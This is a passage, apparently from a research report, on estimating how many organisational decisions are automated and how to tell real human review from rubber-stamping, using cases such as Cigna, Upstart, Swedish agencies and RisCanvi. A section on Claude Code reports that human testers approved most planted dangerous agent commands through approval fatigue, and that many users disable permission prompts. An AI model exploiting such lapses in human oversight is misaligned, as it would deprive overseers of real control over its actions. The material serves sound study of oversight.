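The labels are more useful for following one platform, or one futures product, over time. A rise in TikTok's share between half-years would be informative if TikTok kept the same definition and kept submitting the same kinds of decisions. An analyst can check the definition against TikTok's explanation of its methods and the submissions against the totals in TikTok's own report.

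Trujillo and colleagues also want software to check the platforms' reports against the templates before publication. This would catch errors such as TikTok's use of country codes in place of language codes for seven of the EU's 24 languages. It would miss a fully automated removal that a platform had labeled partially automated, because both labels are valid entries. Finding that error would require the platform's internal record of what its moderators saw and did.

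## Automation rates that businesses and agencies already report

Banks, insurers and public agencies calculate their own automation rates, usually to track costs. These rates are the closest existing figures to the share of decisions that are automated, and some cover millions of decisions. However, most measure how much manual work a process needs, which is not quite the same as measuring who or what made the decisions.

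### Two rates that measure manual work

The straight-through processing rate is the share of transactions completed from start to finish with no manual step:

straight-through processing rate = transactions completed with no manual step ÷ all transactions

The term comes from payments and securities settlement, the exchange of shares and money after a trade. Bank staff used to retype details from one system into another and repair instructions that a computer couldn't process. Repairs cost money and caused delays, so banks tracked how many transactions went through without repair.

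Suppose a bank's customers order 1,000 payments and a clerk has to correct the account number on 40 of them. The straight-through processing rate is 96%, but the customers made all 1,000 decisions to pay. The clerk made no decisions, and the bank's software mostly carried out the customers' choices, apart from checks such as whether the account held enough money.

US health insurers use a similar measure, the auto-adjudication rate. Adjudicating a claim means working out whether the insurer owes anything and how much. Software checks that the patient was insured on the day of treatment, that the plan covers the treatment and that the claim isn't a duplicate, and then applies the agreed price. If the software can't resolve a problem, the claim goes to an employee.

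auto-adjudication rate = claims settled by software with no manual step ÷ all claims processed

This is much closer to an automated share, because paying or refusing a claim is a decision. It still differs because it counts claims as manual even when the person involved may have had no substantive input. Examples are a claim that software settles after a clerk corrects a misspelled name, and a denial that an insurer's doctor signs in seconds.

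Insurers and the companies that sell them claims software often quote auto-adjudication rates, but no one appears to publish a regular series for US health insurance. Different insurers' figures are hard to compare without a shared definition.

### Five rates from the same 1,000 claims

Suppose a health insurer receives 1,000 claims. Its software rejects 100 at intake because details are missing and accepts the other 900. The software settles 720 of those, and employees settle 180. Doctors then correct and resubmit all 100 rejected claims, and the software settles 60 of them and employees settle 40. Later, patients and doctors dispute 90 of the claims that the software settled, so employees decide those again.

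| What the insurer counts | Automated | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first response to each claim, including rejections | 820 | 1,000 | 82% |
| Only claims accepted the first time | 720 | 900 | 80% |
| All claims, after resubmission | 780 | 1,000 | 78% |
| Every decision to pay or refuse, including second decisions | 780 | 1,090 | 72% |
| All claims, with reopened ones counted as manual | 690 | 1,000 | 69% |

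Of these figures, 72% best measures the share of decisions that were automated. It excludes rejections at intake, which didn't settle whether the insurer owed anything, and counts reopened claims twice because the insurer decided them twice. The 69% figure is more useful to a manager who wants to know how many claims never needed an employee.

The choice of denominator also affects trends. If the intake software rejected another 50 claims that employees would otherwise have settled, the rate for claims accepted the first time would rise from 80% to 85%, even though the software would settle the same number of those claims as before.

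### Loans at Upstart

Upstart is a US company that uses AI models to assess borrowers for banks, credit unions and investors. Its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, reports that 91% of loans on its platform were fully automated in the first half of 2026, down from 92% a year earlier. Upstart calculates this percentage as the number of loans originated from end to end with no human involvement required by the company, divided by the number of loans originated.

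The denominator therefore includes only loans that Upstart's customers took out. Upstart also reports a conversion rate of 19.2%, which is the number of loans divided by the number of genuine requests for a loan offer. Out of every 1,000 requests, about 192 became loans, and about 175 of those were fully automated. The automation rate excludes the other 808 requests, which include those from applicants who were refused, turned down an offer or gave up.

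If software alone handled all 808, the automated share of requests would be 98%, and if a person took part in every one, it would be 17%. The true figure is probably near the top of this range, because roughly four million requests didn't become loans in half a year, and having staff examine them all would be expensive. Upstart plans to stop reporting the conversion rate in 2027, saying it no longer reflects how the business is doing. Even this rough calculation will then be difficult for outsiders.

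Upstart's stopping point for the count also varies by loan type. A personal loan counts as automated only if there is no human involvement from the first request until the borrower receives the money. For car loans and home-equity credit lines, the count stops at approval, because some places require a person to act before funding. Approval is the better stopping point for measuring decisions. If software approves a personal loan and an employee then fixes a failed bank transfer, the loan counts as manual even though software made the decision. However, the formula covers only involvement that Upstart itself requires, so it could miss a person at a partner bank or a car dealership.

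PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Automated Credit Origination Process Draws ‘Best Borrowers’* reports a rate of 89% for the last quarter of 2023, for unsecured loans alone. The 2026 rate of 91% also includes car and home-equity loans, and it excludes a new credit line from which customers can borrow repeatedly. Given these differences, the rise is too small to mean much.

The number of automated decisions can also grow rapidly while the automation rate stays stable. The number of loans rose from 613,305 in the first half of 2025 to 983,370 in the first half of 2026. If we ignore the new credit line, the number of fully automated loans rose from about 564,000 to about 895,000, even though their share fell by a percentage point.

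### Claims at Lemonade

Lemonade sells home, renters, pet and car insurance, and customers report their claims to a bot called AI Jim. According to the company's annual report for 2025, the bot took the first report of a claim without human help 96% of the time, but only about 55% of claims were automated from start to finish. The bot sends a claim to an employee if it isn't authorized to settle it or has detected a possible problem.

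According to the annual report, Lemonade also sells 98% of its policies through bots and direct software connections, and another bot handles over half of customer inquiries without a person. An article about AI at Lemonade could accurately quote any of these figures, but only the 55% describes decisions on claims, while the 96% describes collecting information.

For the other 45% of claims, Lemonade's internal claims system gives employees instructions for the next steps, warns them of suspicious activity and, when possible, determines whether the policy covers the claim. If an employee accepts that determination without examining the claim, the claim should count as automated.

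The 55% figure doesn't show in how many of the automated claims a learned model made the decision. Lemonade describes the system as AI, but a bot can collect a claim in fluent conversation and then apply a fixed rule, such as paying the claim because it is below a set limit.

### Benefits, permits and taxes

Sweden has one of the broadest counts of government decisions. *Automated decision-making in public administration* (Swedish National Audit Office, 2020) surveyed central government agencies about their decisions in 2019. The 13 agencies that responded made 148 million decisions about individuals and companies. Of these, 137 million belonged to processes in which software could make the decision, and software made 121 million of those on its own.

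The fully automated share was therefore 82% of all the decisions and 88% of the decisions in automated processes. The full Swedish-language report, Riksrevisionen's *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), gives a third figure, 69%, the average across the agencies' 112 automated processes. This average counts each process equally, and it is lower than 88% because the processes with the most decisions tended to be more automated.

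The auditors looked closely at three processes:

| Process | Decisions in 2019 | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| Parental benefit | 3.3 million | 56% |
| Individuals' income tax | 6.7 million | 89.7% |
| Driving license learner's permits | 353,000 | 56% |

The tax percentage is a share of returns, including those of sole traders, so its base may differ slightly from the 6.7 million decisions.

The national totals are less certain than they look because agencies don't normally add up all their decisions and had to estimate the totals for the survey. The survey also left out decisions that don't concern the public directly, such as hiring and purchasing. There are likely far fewer of these than decisions that do, but people probably make most of them, so the automated share of all agency decisions was probably below 82%.

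The label "automated" is ambiguous too. When the software stops a case, an official can either decide it or fix the problem and return the case for the software to decide. Riksrevisionen defines automated decision-making as a process in which no official looks at the case, but its diagram labels the outcome of a returned case an automated decision. An agency that followed the diagram would report a higher share of automated decisions than one that followed the definition. Some officials who returned cases may have settled a substantive question, such as whether a parent was covered by Swedish social insurance, while others may only have corrected a typing error.

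German tax offices work in a similar way. They may issue an assessment entirely by computer if nothing in the case calls for an official, according to a government reply to parliamentary questions published by the Bundestag. Risk-management software helps them choose which cases to check more closely. In the reply, cases that go through automatically are called "Autofälle" (automatic cases). Their share of all assessments would be the German equivalent of Sweden's 89.7%, but a current national figure is hard to find.

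Counts from 2025 or 2026 that cover as many agencies as the Swedish one are also hard to find. Sweden's figures are seven years old, so they are more useful as an example of how to do such a count than as evidence of how much governments automate today.

### Why these rates differ from AI's share

According to the audit, the Swedish agencies automated 82% of their decisions, but none of their 148 million decisions used AI. Swedish agencies began automating decisions in the 1970s, and most of the work consists of checking clear conditions, such as whether a parent has already received another benefit for the same days, which software can do with fixed rules. The checks on health insurance claims described above can also run on fixed rules, so a high auto-adjudication rate is not evidence of much AI. Upstart's models, however, assess the borrower's risk, so most of its automated approvals are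 probably AI decisions.

Organizations also tend to automate approvals before refusals. The Swedish parental benefit system never refuses an application, even in part, and an official decides any application it can't approve. If 10% of the decisions in 2019 were full or partial refusals, the reported automation rate of 56% would mean that software made 62% of the approvals and none of the refusals. Refusals are often the decisions that people most want a human to make, so an analyst should calculate a separate rate for them.

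Counting refusals can raise or lower a reported automation rate. The parental benefit figures include refusals in the denominator, which lowers the rate. Upstart's formula leaves them out, and including them would probably raise its rate. A health insurer's software may refuse some claims by itself, such as duplicates, so its auto-adjudication rate can include both automated approvals and refusals.

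The cases that reach people are usually harder. In Sweden, software handles cases with clear conditions, and officials handle those that need judgment, investigation or more information. Parental benefit decisions took 8.3 days on average in 2019, and fully automated ones took 3.1, so the 44% that were not fully automated must have averaged about 15 days. Some of that time was probably spent waiting for documents.

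Harder cases may also involve more money. Suppose an insurer's software settles 55% of claims for an average of $300 each, and employees settle the rest for an average of $3,000. The software decides 55% of the claims but only 11% of the money paid. Managers may have created this split deliberately by capping the payments that software can approve.

### How organizations misstate their rates

Nate was a shopping app that promised to use AI to complete purchases on any retail website. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against its founder, Albert Saniger, who raised more than $40 million. Prosecutors allege that Saniger told investors the app was fully automated apart from unusual cases, when its true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors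 at a call center in the Philippines allegedly completed the purchases by hand.

Prosecutors also allege that in late 2021, Saniger had engineers build simple bots to complete some purchases alongside the contractors. If so, the app's automated share was no longer zero, but the bots' purchases were still not evidence of the AI that Saniger had advertised.

Saniger was charged in April 2025 with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has filed a parallel civil case. As of early December 2026, there don't appear to be any public reports of a plea, trial or verdict, so the claims about Nate remain allegations.

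Even an accurate automation rate from Nate would have been a poor measure of decisions, because the customer chose what to buy and the app's job was to select the right size, enter the address and confirm the order. The case is more useful as a warning against relying on a reported rate alone. According to prosecutors, Nate had an internal dashboard showing its automation rate, and Saniger restricted access to it and told employees to keep the rate secret. An analyst who receives only a percentage should ask for the records behind it and compare them with payroll and contractors' invoices. A company that reports that software handles nearly everything but pays hundreds of people to process transactions needs to explain what those people do.

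Most misleading rates don't involve fraud. A company can quote its rate for taking in claims as though it were the rate for settling them, or report only its most automated product. It can also decide not to count contractors' work as human involvement. Companies have a reason to choose the more flattering figure when they present automation to investors as a source of profit, as Upstart does.

An organization can also raise its automation rate by checking fewer cases manually. The Swedish auditors found that the three agencies they examined did too little manual checking of cases with a high risk of fraud or error. If an agency switches off a check that sent 5% of cases to officials, its automated share can immediately rise by up to five percentage points, even though its software is no more capable. An analyst who sees a sudden increase should ask which checks changed.

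### Using the rates in an estimate

A reported rate is only useful for estimating the automated share if it refers to decisions and has a known denominator. Some of the rates above meet these conditions better than others:

| Reported rate | What it could estimate | Main correction |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-through processing of payments | Very little, since customers choose the payments | Count only the bank's own decisions, such as blocking a payment |
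| Health insurers' auto-adjudication rates | Automated share of claim decisions | Remove rejections at intake and add second decisions on reopened claims |
| Upstart's 91% | Automated share of loans made | Add refusals and offers that borrowers didn't accept |
| Lemonade's 55% | Automated share of claim decisions | Find out how Lemonade counts reopened claims |
| Sweden's 121 million out of 148 million | Automated share of decisions about the public in 2019 | Check how agencies counted cases that officials returned to the software |

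Missing decisions are fairly simple to add if the organization can count them. Let N be the number of decisions behind the reported rate r, and let M be the number of missing decisions, of which software made a share m. The corrected automated share is

(rN + mM) ÷ (N + M)

Suppose a lender reports that 91% of its 200 loans were fully automated but leaves out 300 refusals. If software made all the refusals, the automated share of the 500 decisions is 96%. If employees examined half of them, the share is 66%. The published rate is 91% in both cases, so the analyst needs a count of the refusals and at least a rough estimate of how many were automated.

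To estimate the AI share from the automated share, the analyst must also list the systems involved and identify what determines the outcome in each. Doing this for Sweden reduced the AI share to zero for 2019, and the agencies would have to repeat the analysis to find out whether that is still true. A lender or insurer could do the same for each product.

The count of manual cases also needs correcting for formal approvals, as in the hypothetical insurer's log. Lemonade counts 55% of claims as automated. If employees gave only formal approval to half of the rest, the automated share would be 77.5%.

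## Telling real human review from formal approval

The corrected figure for Lemonade was based on the assumption that employees gave only formal approval to half of the claims they handled, but no insurer can get that proportion directly from its log. Even when Meyer personally refuses a claim, an ordinary log entry doesn't show whether Meyer examined the case or could have changed its outcome.

An analyst can fairly easily check whether reviewers could change the outcome. The review screen shows whether there is an option to disagree, how many extra steps disagreeing takes, and whether the reviewer's role allows it. It is much harder to tell whether reviewers examined the case. Ordinary records give indirect evidence, and a company can get better evidence by experimenting with its own review process.

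### Review times

If the software records when a reviewer opens a case and when they submit a decision, the time between the two is the longest they can have spent on it in that session. Suppose a claim file contains 600 words. Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so the whole file takes about two and a half minutes to read. An experienced reviewer might need only one 100-word letter, which takes 25 seconds. A four-second review is too short to read either.

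A fixed cutoff of 25 seconds would put a review of 24 seconds and one of 26 seconds in different categories. An analyst can avoid this by fitting a mixture model, which treats the recorded times as coming from two overlapping groups, one fast and one slow. If π is the share of reviews in the fast group, the distribution of all review times t is

f(t) = π × f_fast(t) + (1 − π) × f_slow(t)

A few reviews usually take far longer than the rest, so analysts often assume that the logarithm of review time follows a bell curve in each group. The software starts with a guess about the two groups and calculates the probability that each review belongs to each group. It uses those probabilities to improve the guess, then repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

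Suppose the model puts 60% of reviews in a fast group with a median of four seconds and 40% in a slow group with a median of three minutes. If the standard deviations of the log times are 0.5 and 0.6, a 20-second review has an 89% chance of belonging to the fast group.

The fast group could contain simple claims that a reviewer can settle from the amount on the first screen, rather than careless reviews. The analyst should therefore fit the model separately for each kind of case and compare the fast group's review times with the time needed to read that kind of file. This comparison can give good evidence that some reviews were too short. Longer times are weak evidence that a review was thorough, because a reviewer may leave a case open while taking a phone call.

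### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known review times come from Cigna, a large US health insurer. Its PXDX system checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of those for which Cigna will pay for the test or treatment. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, a Cigna doctor signs a denial. According to internal documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

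At an average of 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at that rate. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds.

When reviewers approve cases in batches, the average time per case can't show how long they spent on any one of them. In Cigna's case, other evidence suggests that the doctors didn't examine the claims. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed without seeing patient records, and Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It disputed the description of PXDX as letting doctors reject claims without examining them, and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.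 It declined to give further details.

If the former employees are right, the 300,000 denials were automated decisions despite the doctors' signatures. The system applied a fixed list, so they were not AI decisions. The denials also aren't enough to calculate the share of Cigna's decisions that were automated, because it is unclear how many claims PXDX approved.

A log of which documents a reviewer opened would have been more direct evidence than the timings. An analyst could list the documents needed to judge each kind of claim, then count the reviews in which nobody opened them. This count can overstate inattention if the approval screen already includes a good summary or the reviewer read the file the day before, and understate it if the software opens documents automatically. Combining the count with timings helps, because a reviewer who had the key letter open for 40 seconds at least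 had time to read it.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Many organizations already record their override rate, the share of machine recommendations that reviewers change. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that reviewers change, and f the share of correct ones that they change. Then

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

If reviewers change only wrong recommendations, the override rate is 2% both when 2% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers change all of those, and when 20% are wrong and they change a tenth of those. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs a separate estimate of either the machine's errors or the reviewers' ability to notice them.

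Counselors in Poland's job centers rarely overrode the scoring tool they used from 2014 to 2019. The tool sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. It filled in eight of the 24 answers from existing records, and a counselor interviewed the person and entered the other 16. The tool then added up the points and recommended a profile, which the counselor could change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counselors changed only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counselors had changed at least one.

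Accuracy alone does not explain the low rate. Delobelle, Scott and colleagues conclude in *Time to Question if We Should* that the system ran almost automatically, with counselors accepting profiles even when they knew them to be wrong. Counselors who wanted to change a profile had to write a justification, and an on-screen message reminded them that the system registered every change. They also had little time, with interviews averaging 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, most interviews took four minutes or less.

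But counselors could also affect the result before the software calculated it. They asked open questions and chose the closest answers from a list that the unemployed person couldn't see. The list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness or a criminal record. Some counselors recorded homelessness as "too much competition" or "health restrictions", and some made sure homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their score.

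Counselors differed in how much they relied on the tool. *Profiling the unemployed* (Niklas) reports that many treated the computer as the decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis or adjusted it to what the person wanted. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that counselors critical of the algorithm worked around it without openly correcting it.

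An analyst using only the override log would probably count 99.4% of the profiles as automated. That share would be too high, because a counselor who picks answers to produce a particular profile has made the decision. The available figures don't show how often this happened. If the software kept earlier versions of the answers, an analyst could look for counselors who edited them until the profile changed. An unusual number of scores just past the boundary between two profiles would also be suspicious.

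The Polish rate may not be typical of other offices. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 article on the same tool, found that caseworkers' oversight depended on policy, organization, professionalism and technology. Two offices using the same software could have different override rates because one has more staff or makes disagreement easier.

For written work, the nearest equivalent to an override rate is how much a person edits the AI's draft. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found some users who appeared to send AI-written personal messages word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But a person who sends a draft unchanged may have read it carefully and agreed with it, and the paper notes that deferring to AI isn't necessarily harmful. Satisfaction ratings don't establish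 whether the review was real either, since users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which the AI was more likely to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

### RisCanvi's 95% agreement

Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend, harm themselves or break the terms of temporary release. Staff interview each inmate every six months and enter up to 43 risk factors, and a formula then rates the risk as low, medium or high. About 100 of the 750 staff who use the tool are "validators", who check the rating. An official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' rating matched the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

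The 95% figure is an official's estimate about risk ratings. Parole is a separate, later decision that the rating informs, so the figure doesn't mean that software makes 95% of parole decisions. Even for the ratings, it is unclear whether the validators agreed after thinking about the case or simply accepted the result.

Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts. Similar accuracy alone wouldn't produce 95% agreement. If two judges each classified 70% of inmates correctly as high or low risk, and their errors were unrelated, they would agree in only 58% of cases. The validators and the algorithm should agree more often than that because they use much of the same information. But Castillo Ocaranza also found that the tool tends to be more lenient than the experts, so validators working alone would presumably rate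 some inmates as riskier than the tool does.

Some staff may not be able to tell when a rating is wrong. Eticas Foundation's *Automating (In)Justice*, an outside audit, found that professionals who use RisCanvi often don't fully understand how it works. According to AlgorithmWatch, an outside researcher calculated from data published in 2014 that 82% of the tool's predictions of reoffending were wrong. These false alarms are not evidence of careless validation, because even a careful validator couldn't have known in advance which predictions would be wrong.

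A better test would use RisCanvi's known weaknesses. Euronews (2024) reports that an audit by the data firm Dribia found no serious bias by age, gender or nationality overall, but that the tool underestimated the risk of self-harm among women and young people. If validators were examining cases, they might raise self-harm ratings for these groups more often than other ratings. If they did not, they may not have been looking closely, or they may have underestimated the same risk.

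### Hiding the recommendation

A company can measure how much recommendations affect reviewers by withholding them in a random sample of cases. The software still produces a recommendation for each of these cases, so an analyst can later calculate how often reviewers agreed with it without seeing it.

Suppose validators agree with 95% of the ratings they see and 80% of the ratings hidden from them. Seeing the rating changed the outcome in at least 15% of cases, and in most of the others the validators would have reached the algorithm's answer anyway. If they agreed with only 50% of the hidden ratings, seeing the rating would have changed at least 45% of outcomes. These are minimums because some validators might also move away from the algorithm's answer after seeing it, which would offset part of the increase in agreement.

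With 1,000 cases in each group, the margin of error on the 15-point difference is about three points, so a large agency could run this test quickly. It would still need people who can decide without the recommendation. Hiding the recommendation could also harm the people affected by the decisions if the machine is more accurate than the reviewers. Reviewers may work harder when the recommendation is hidden, so the experiment can't show how carefully they read ordinary cases.

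Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, ran a laboratory study with a machine-learning variant of RisCanvi. Participants predicted whether a released prisoner would be back in prison within two years. Some also saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their prediction. Their predictions tended to move toward the algorithm's and became slightly more accurate. Participants with relevant training, some of whom used RisCanvi at work, outperformed people recruited online.

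A person who follows a recommendation may still be thinking about the case, and may be right to follow it. The professionals in Portela and colleagues' focus groups opposed full automation but valued the tool for double-checking difficult cases. The experiment can't show how prison staff behave under their normal workload, since no inmate's release depended on the answers.

Asking reviewers for a judgment before showing them the recommendation, as in this study, lets an analyst compare their judgments before and after they see it. Forming their own view first may also improve their review. This could be a good permanent rule, but it makes the results a poor estimate of how carefully people reviewed cases before the rule was introduced.

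### Planted errors

Another test is to insert a recommendation that a careful reviewer would reject and see whether the actual reviewers reject it. Airport security uses a similar test, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of bags. An insurer could plant a recommendation to refuse a claim that the policy clearly covers, as long as it stops the refusal from reaching the customer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of this kind. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software, and by default it used to ask the user's permission before many actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the request's text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but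 not what the study measured.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

A 13.6% detection rate doesn't mean that testers examined only 13.6% of requests. Let s be the share of requests that they examined and d the chance that someone who examined the dangerous one would reject it. If nobody rejected it without examining it, then

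detection rate = s × d

Testers examined 13.6% of such requests if everyone who examined the command rejected it, and 27% if only half of them did. Planted errors therefore give a minimum for s, and an analyst can narrow the range by asking a separate group to study the same errors with plenty of time.

The test is strong evidence that people miss dangerous requests during long sessions, because the sample is large and the command was supposed to be obvious. It is weaker evidence about the exact rate in real work. The testers might have been more careless because they weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose, or more careful because they knew they were in a study. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, since it was making the automated checker the default. Willison (2026), an independent developer, agrees in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default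 in Claude Code* that confirmation fatigue is real, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that the checker stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Reviewers may catch an absurd recommendation but miss a plausible mistake, so the company should plant both kinds. Planting too many could make reviewers more alert than usual. If they learn that one case in 20 is fake, the detection rate will overstate how carefully they reviewed last year's claims.

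### How often users approve or interrupt agents

Anthropic has also published data from real use of Claude Code, in which users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. The difference suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan than to a request to run one command, though plans may also contain more to object to. Most of the approved commands were probably safe, so the 97% alone doesn't show how many approvals were careless.

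The 97% also covers only actions that produced a request. Users can let the agent take certain actions without asking, or turn the requests off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned requests off at some point or had told the agent to stop asking about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with requests off. Actions that ran without a request had no approval at the time and are not counted in either the 97% or the 3%.

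Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how oversight changes as users gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work from start to stop.

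Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but during the 91% of turns without an interruption, the user might have been watching closely or not watching at all. Some interruptions also weren't corrections. Users gave missing information or corrections in 32% of them, stopped an agent that was slow or excessive in 17%, and changed their requirements in 5%.

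Anthropic estimates that a person is involved in some way in 73% of tool calls made by agents that other companies build on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending a message. Claude classified the calls from their records and sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so Anthropic treats the estimate as an upper bound. However, Anthropic can't see reviews that happen later in a customer's own systems. The sample also gives more weight to agents that take many small steps, especially in programming.

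None of these rates measures the automated share of decisions. A programmer might let an agent make 300 edits without approval, then read the finished code carefully before deciding to release it. The decision to release the code would then have substantive human input. Software changes can also affect the rates. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing manual approval with its automated checker as the default on several plans, so manual approvals will probably fall even if users are as attentive as before.

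### The legal tests

European data protection law distinguishes real review from formal approval. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an organization cannot avoid this restriction just by having an employee approve every result. The oversight must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

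In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in several decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. The court didn't need to estimate how often Uber's reviewers paid attention, because the case was about particular drivers and Uber had to prove that its staff were involved.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores. A woman had complained after a lender refused her a loan based on SCHUFA's information. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the applicant might not be able to get an explanation of the score from either company. According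 to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

The ruling leaves organizations less room to describe an influential score as mere information, a problem that the law professor Alejandro Huergo had pointed out to AlgorithmWatch in connection with RisCanvi. It also complicates counting, because an analyst who included both the score and the refusal would have two decisions for one loan application. For the lender's automated share, it is simpler to count the refusal once and then check whether anyone at the lender examined the application.

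The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, but the act itself doesn't set a minimum review time or override rate.

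The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study that covers RisCanvi, argues that this requirement is ineffective in practice. The Polish case shows one way that could happen, since counselors had the formal power to change a profile but good reasons not to use it.

### Could the person have changed the outcome, and would they?

A causal test would separate two questions that the legal tests tend to combine. The first is whether the person had the authority, time and information to change the outcome. The second is whether they would have changed it if the facts of the case had called for a different one.

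The second question has to be about what Meyer would have decided if the facts of the case had been different. Asking only whether Meyer would have changed this particular refusal can't distinguish a careful reviewer who correctly agreed with the machine from one who never opened the file. Suppose Y(r, x) is the outcome when the machine recommends r and the facts of the case are x. The reviewer responds to the case if changing x while keeping r fixed changes the outcome, and the recommendation influences the reviewer if changing r while keeping x fixed changes it.

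Both can be true of the same reviewer. Planted errors mainly test whether people respond to the facts, and hiding the recommendation tests how much it influences them. Here is how the legal and causal tests would probably apply to four invented situations, assuming each decision is significant enough for the law to cover it:

| Situation | GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling | UK act | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
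| A doctor signs denials in batches without opening files | Solely automated | No meaningful involvement | No substantive input |
| A clerk refuses nearly everyone with a low credit score from an outside agency | The score is already an automated decision | Depends on what the clerk examines | Depends on whether strong evidence of income would change the result |
| A reviewer reads every file and agrees with 99% of recommendations | Usually not solely automated | Meaningful involvement | Substantive input, if the reviewer would reject a bad recommendation |
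| A reviewer reads every file but can't change the result | Solely automated | No meaningful involvement | No substantive input |

The causal test is better than the legal tests for estimating the automated share because it applies to small decisions as well as significant ones. But nobody can observe what a reviewer would have done if the facts of a case had been different. Experiments can estimate the share of reviews that were substantive, but they can't prove that Meyer's review of claim 1042 was one of them. A court deciding a complaint about that claim would need evidence specific to it, such as notes or a record of the documents Meyer opened.

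A reviewer who agrees with an earlier decision may still have considered it carefully, as one of the Cigna denials shows. Nick van Terheyden appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the refusal because the records didn't show an earlier vitamin D deficiency. An outside doctor later found the test justified, and Cigna paid. If the second doctor read the file and had the power to approve payment, the appeal decision had substantive human input, even though the outcome stayed the same and was probably wrong.

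### The surveillance objection

Timing reviewers and recording which documents they open is workplace surveillance. The data can reveal who works slowly, who takes breaks and who disagrees with management. Employers could use it to discipline staff or supervise them more tightly, even if they first collected it to check that people have real control over decisions.

Monitoring can also change the behavior it is meant to measure. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many PXDX cases they had handled, which gave them a reason to work faster. In Poland, recording every override discouraged counselors from making them. Reviewers could meet a 30-second minimum review time by leaving each file open without reading it.

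To estimate the automated share, an analyst needs to know what proportion of reviews were substantive, not which employees did them, so most of this monitoring is avoidable. Anthropic's study of agent use leaves out groups of actions that involve too few customers, and an employer could similarly withhold results for small teams. That wouldn't always hide individual results. Three doctors signed about 264,000 of Cigna's denials in two months, so even a company-wide average would mostly have described them.

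Other safeguards include telling staff what the software records, deleting names once an analyst has matched the reviews to cases, and barring managers from using the data in performance reviews. In Germany, works councils, which represent a company's employees, have a say over technology that can monitor staff, so they could insist on such limits before measurement begins. A company can also measure for only a few weeks a year and audit a random sample of cases to estimate the total.

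Planting errors requires particular care because it involves deceiving employees. Staff representatives could agree to the method in advance without knowing which cases are fake, and the company could promise not to punish anyone for missing one. The software should ask for a short reason on a random sample of approvals as well as overrides, so that agreeing with the machine is not always easier.

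## Decisions made through settings, rules and model updates

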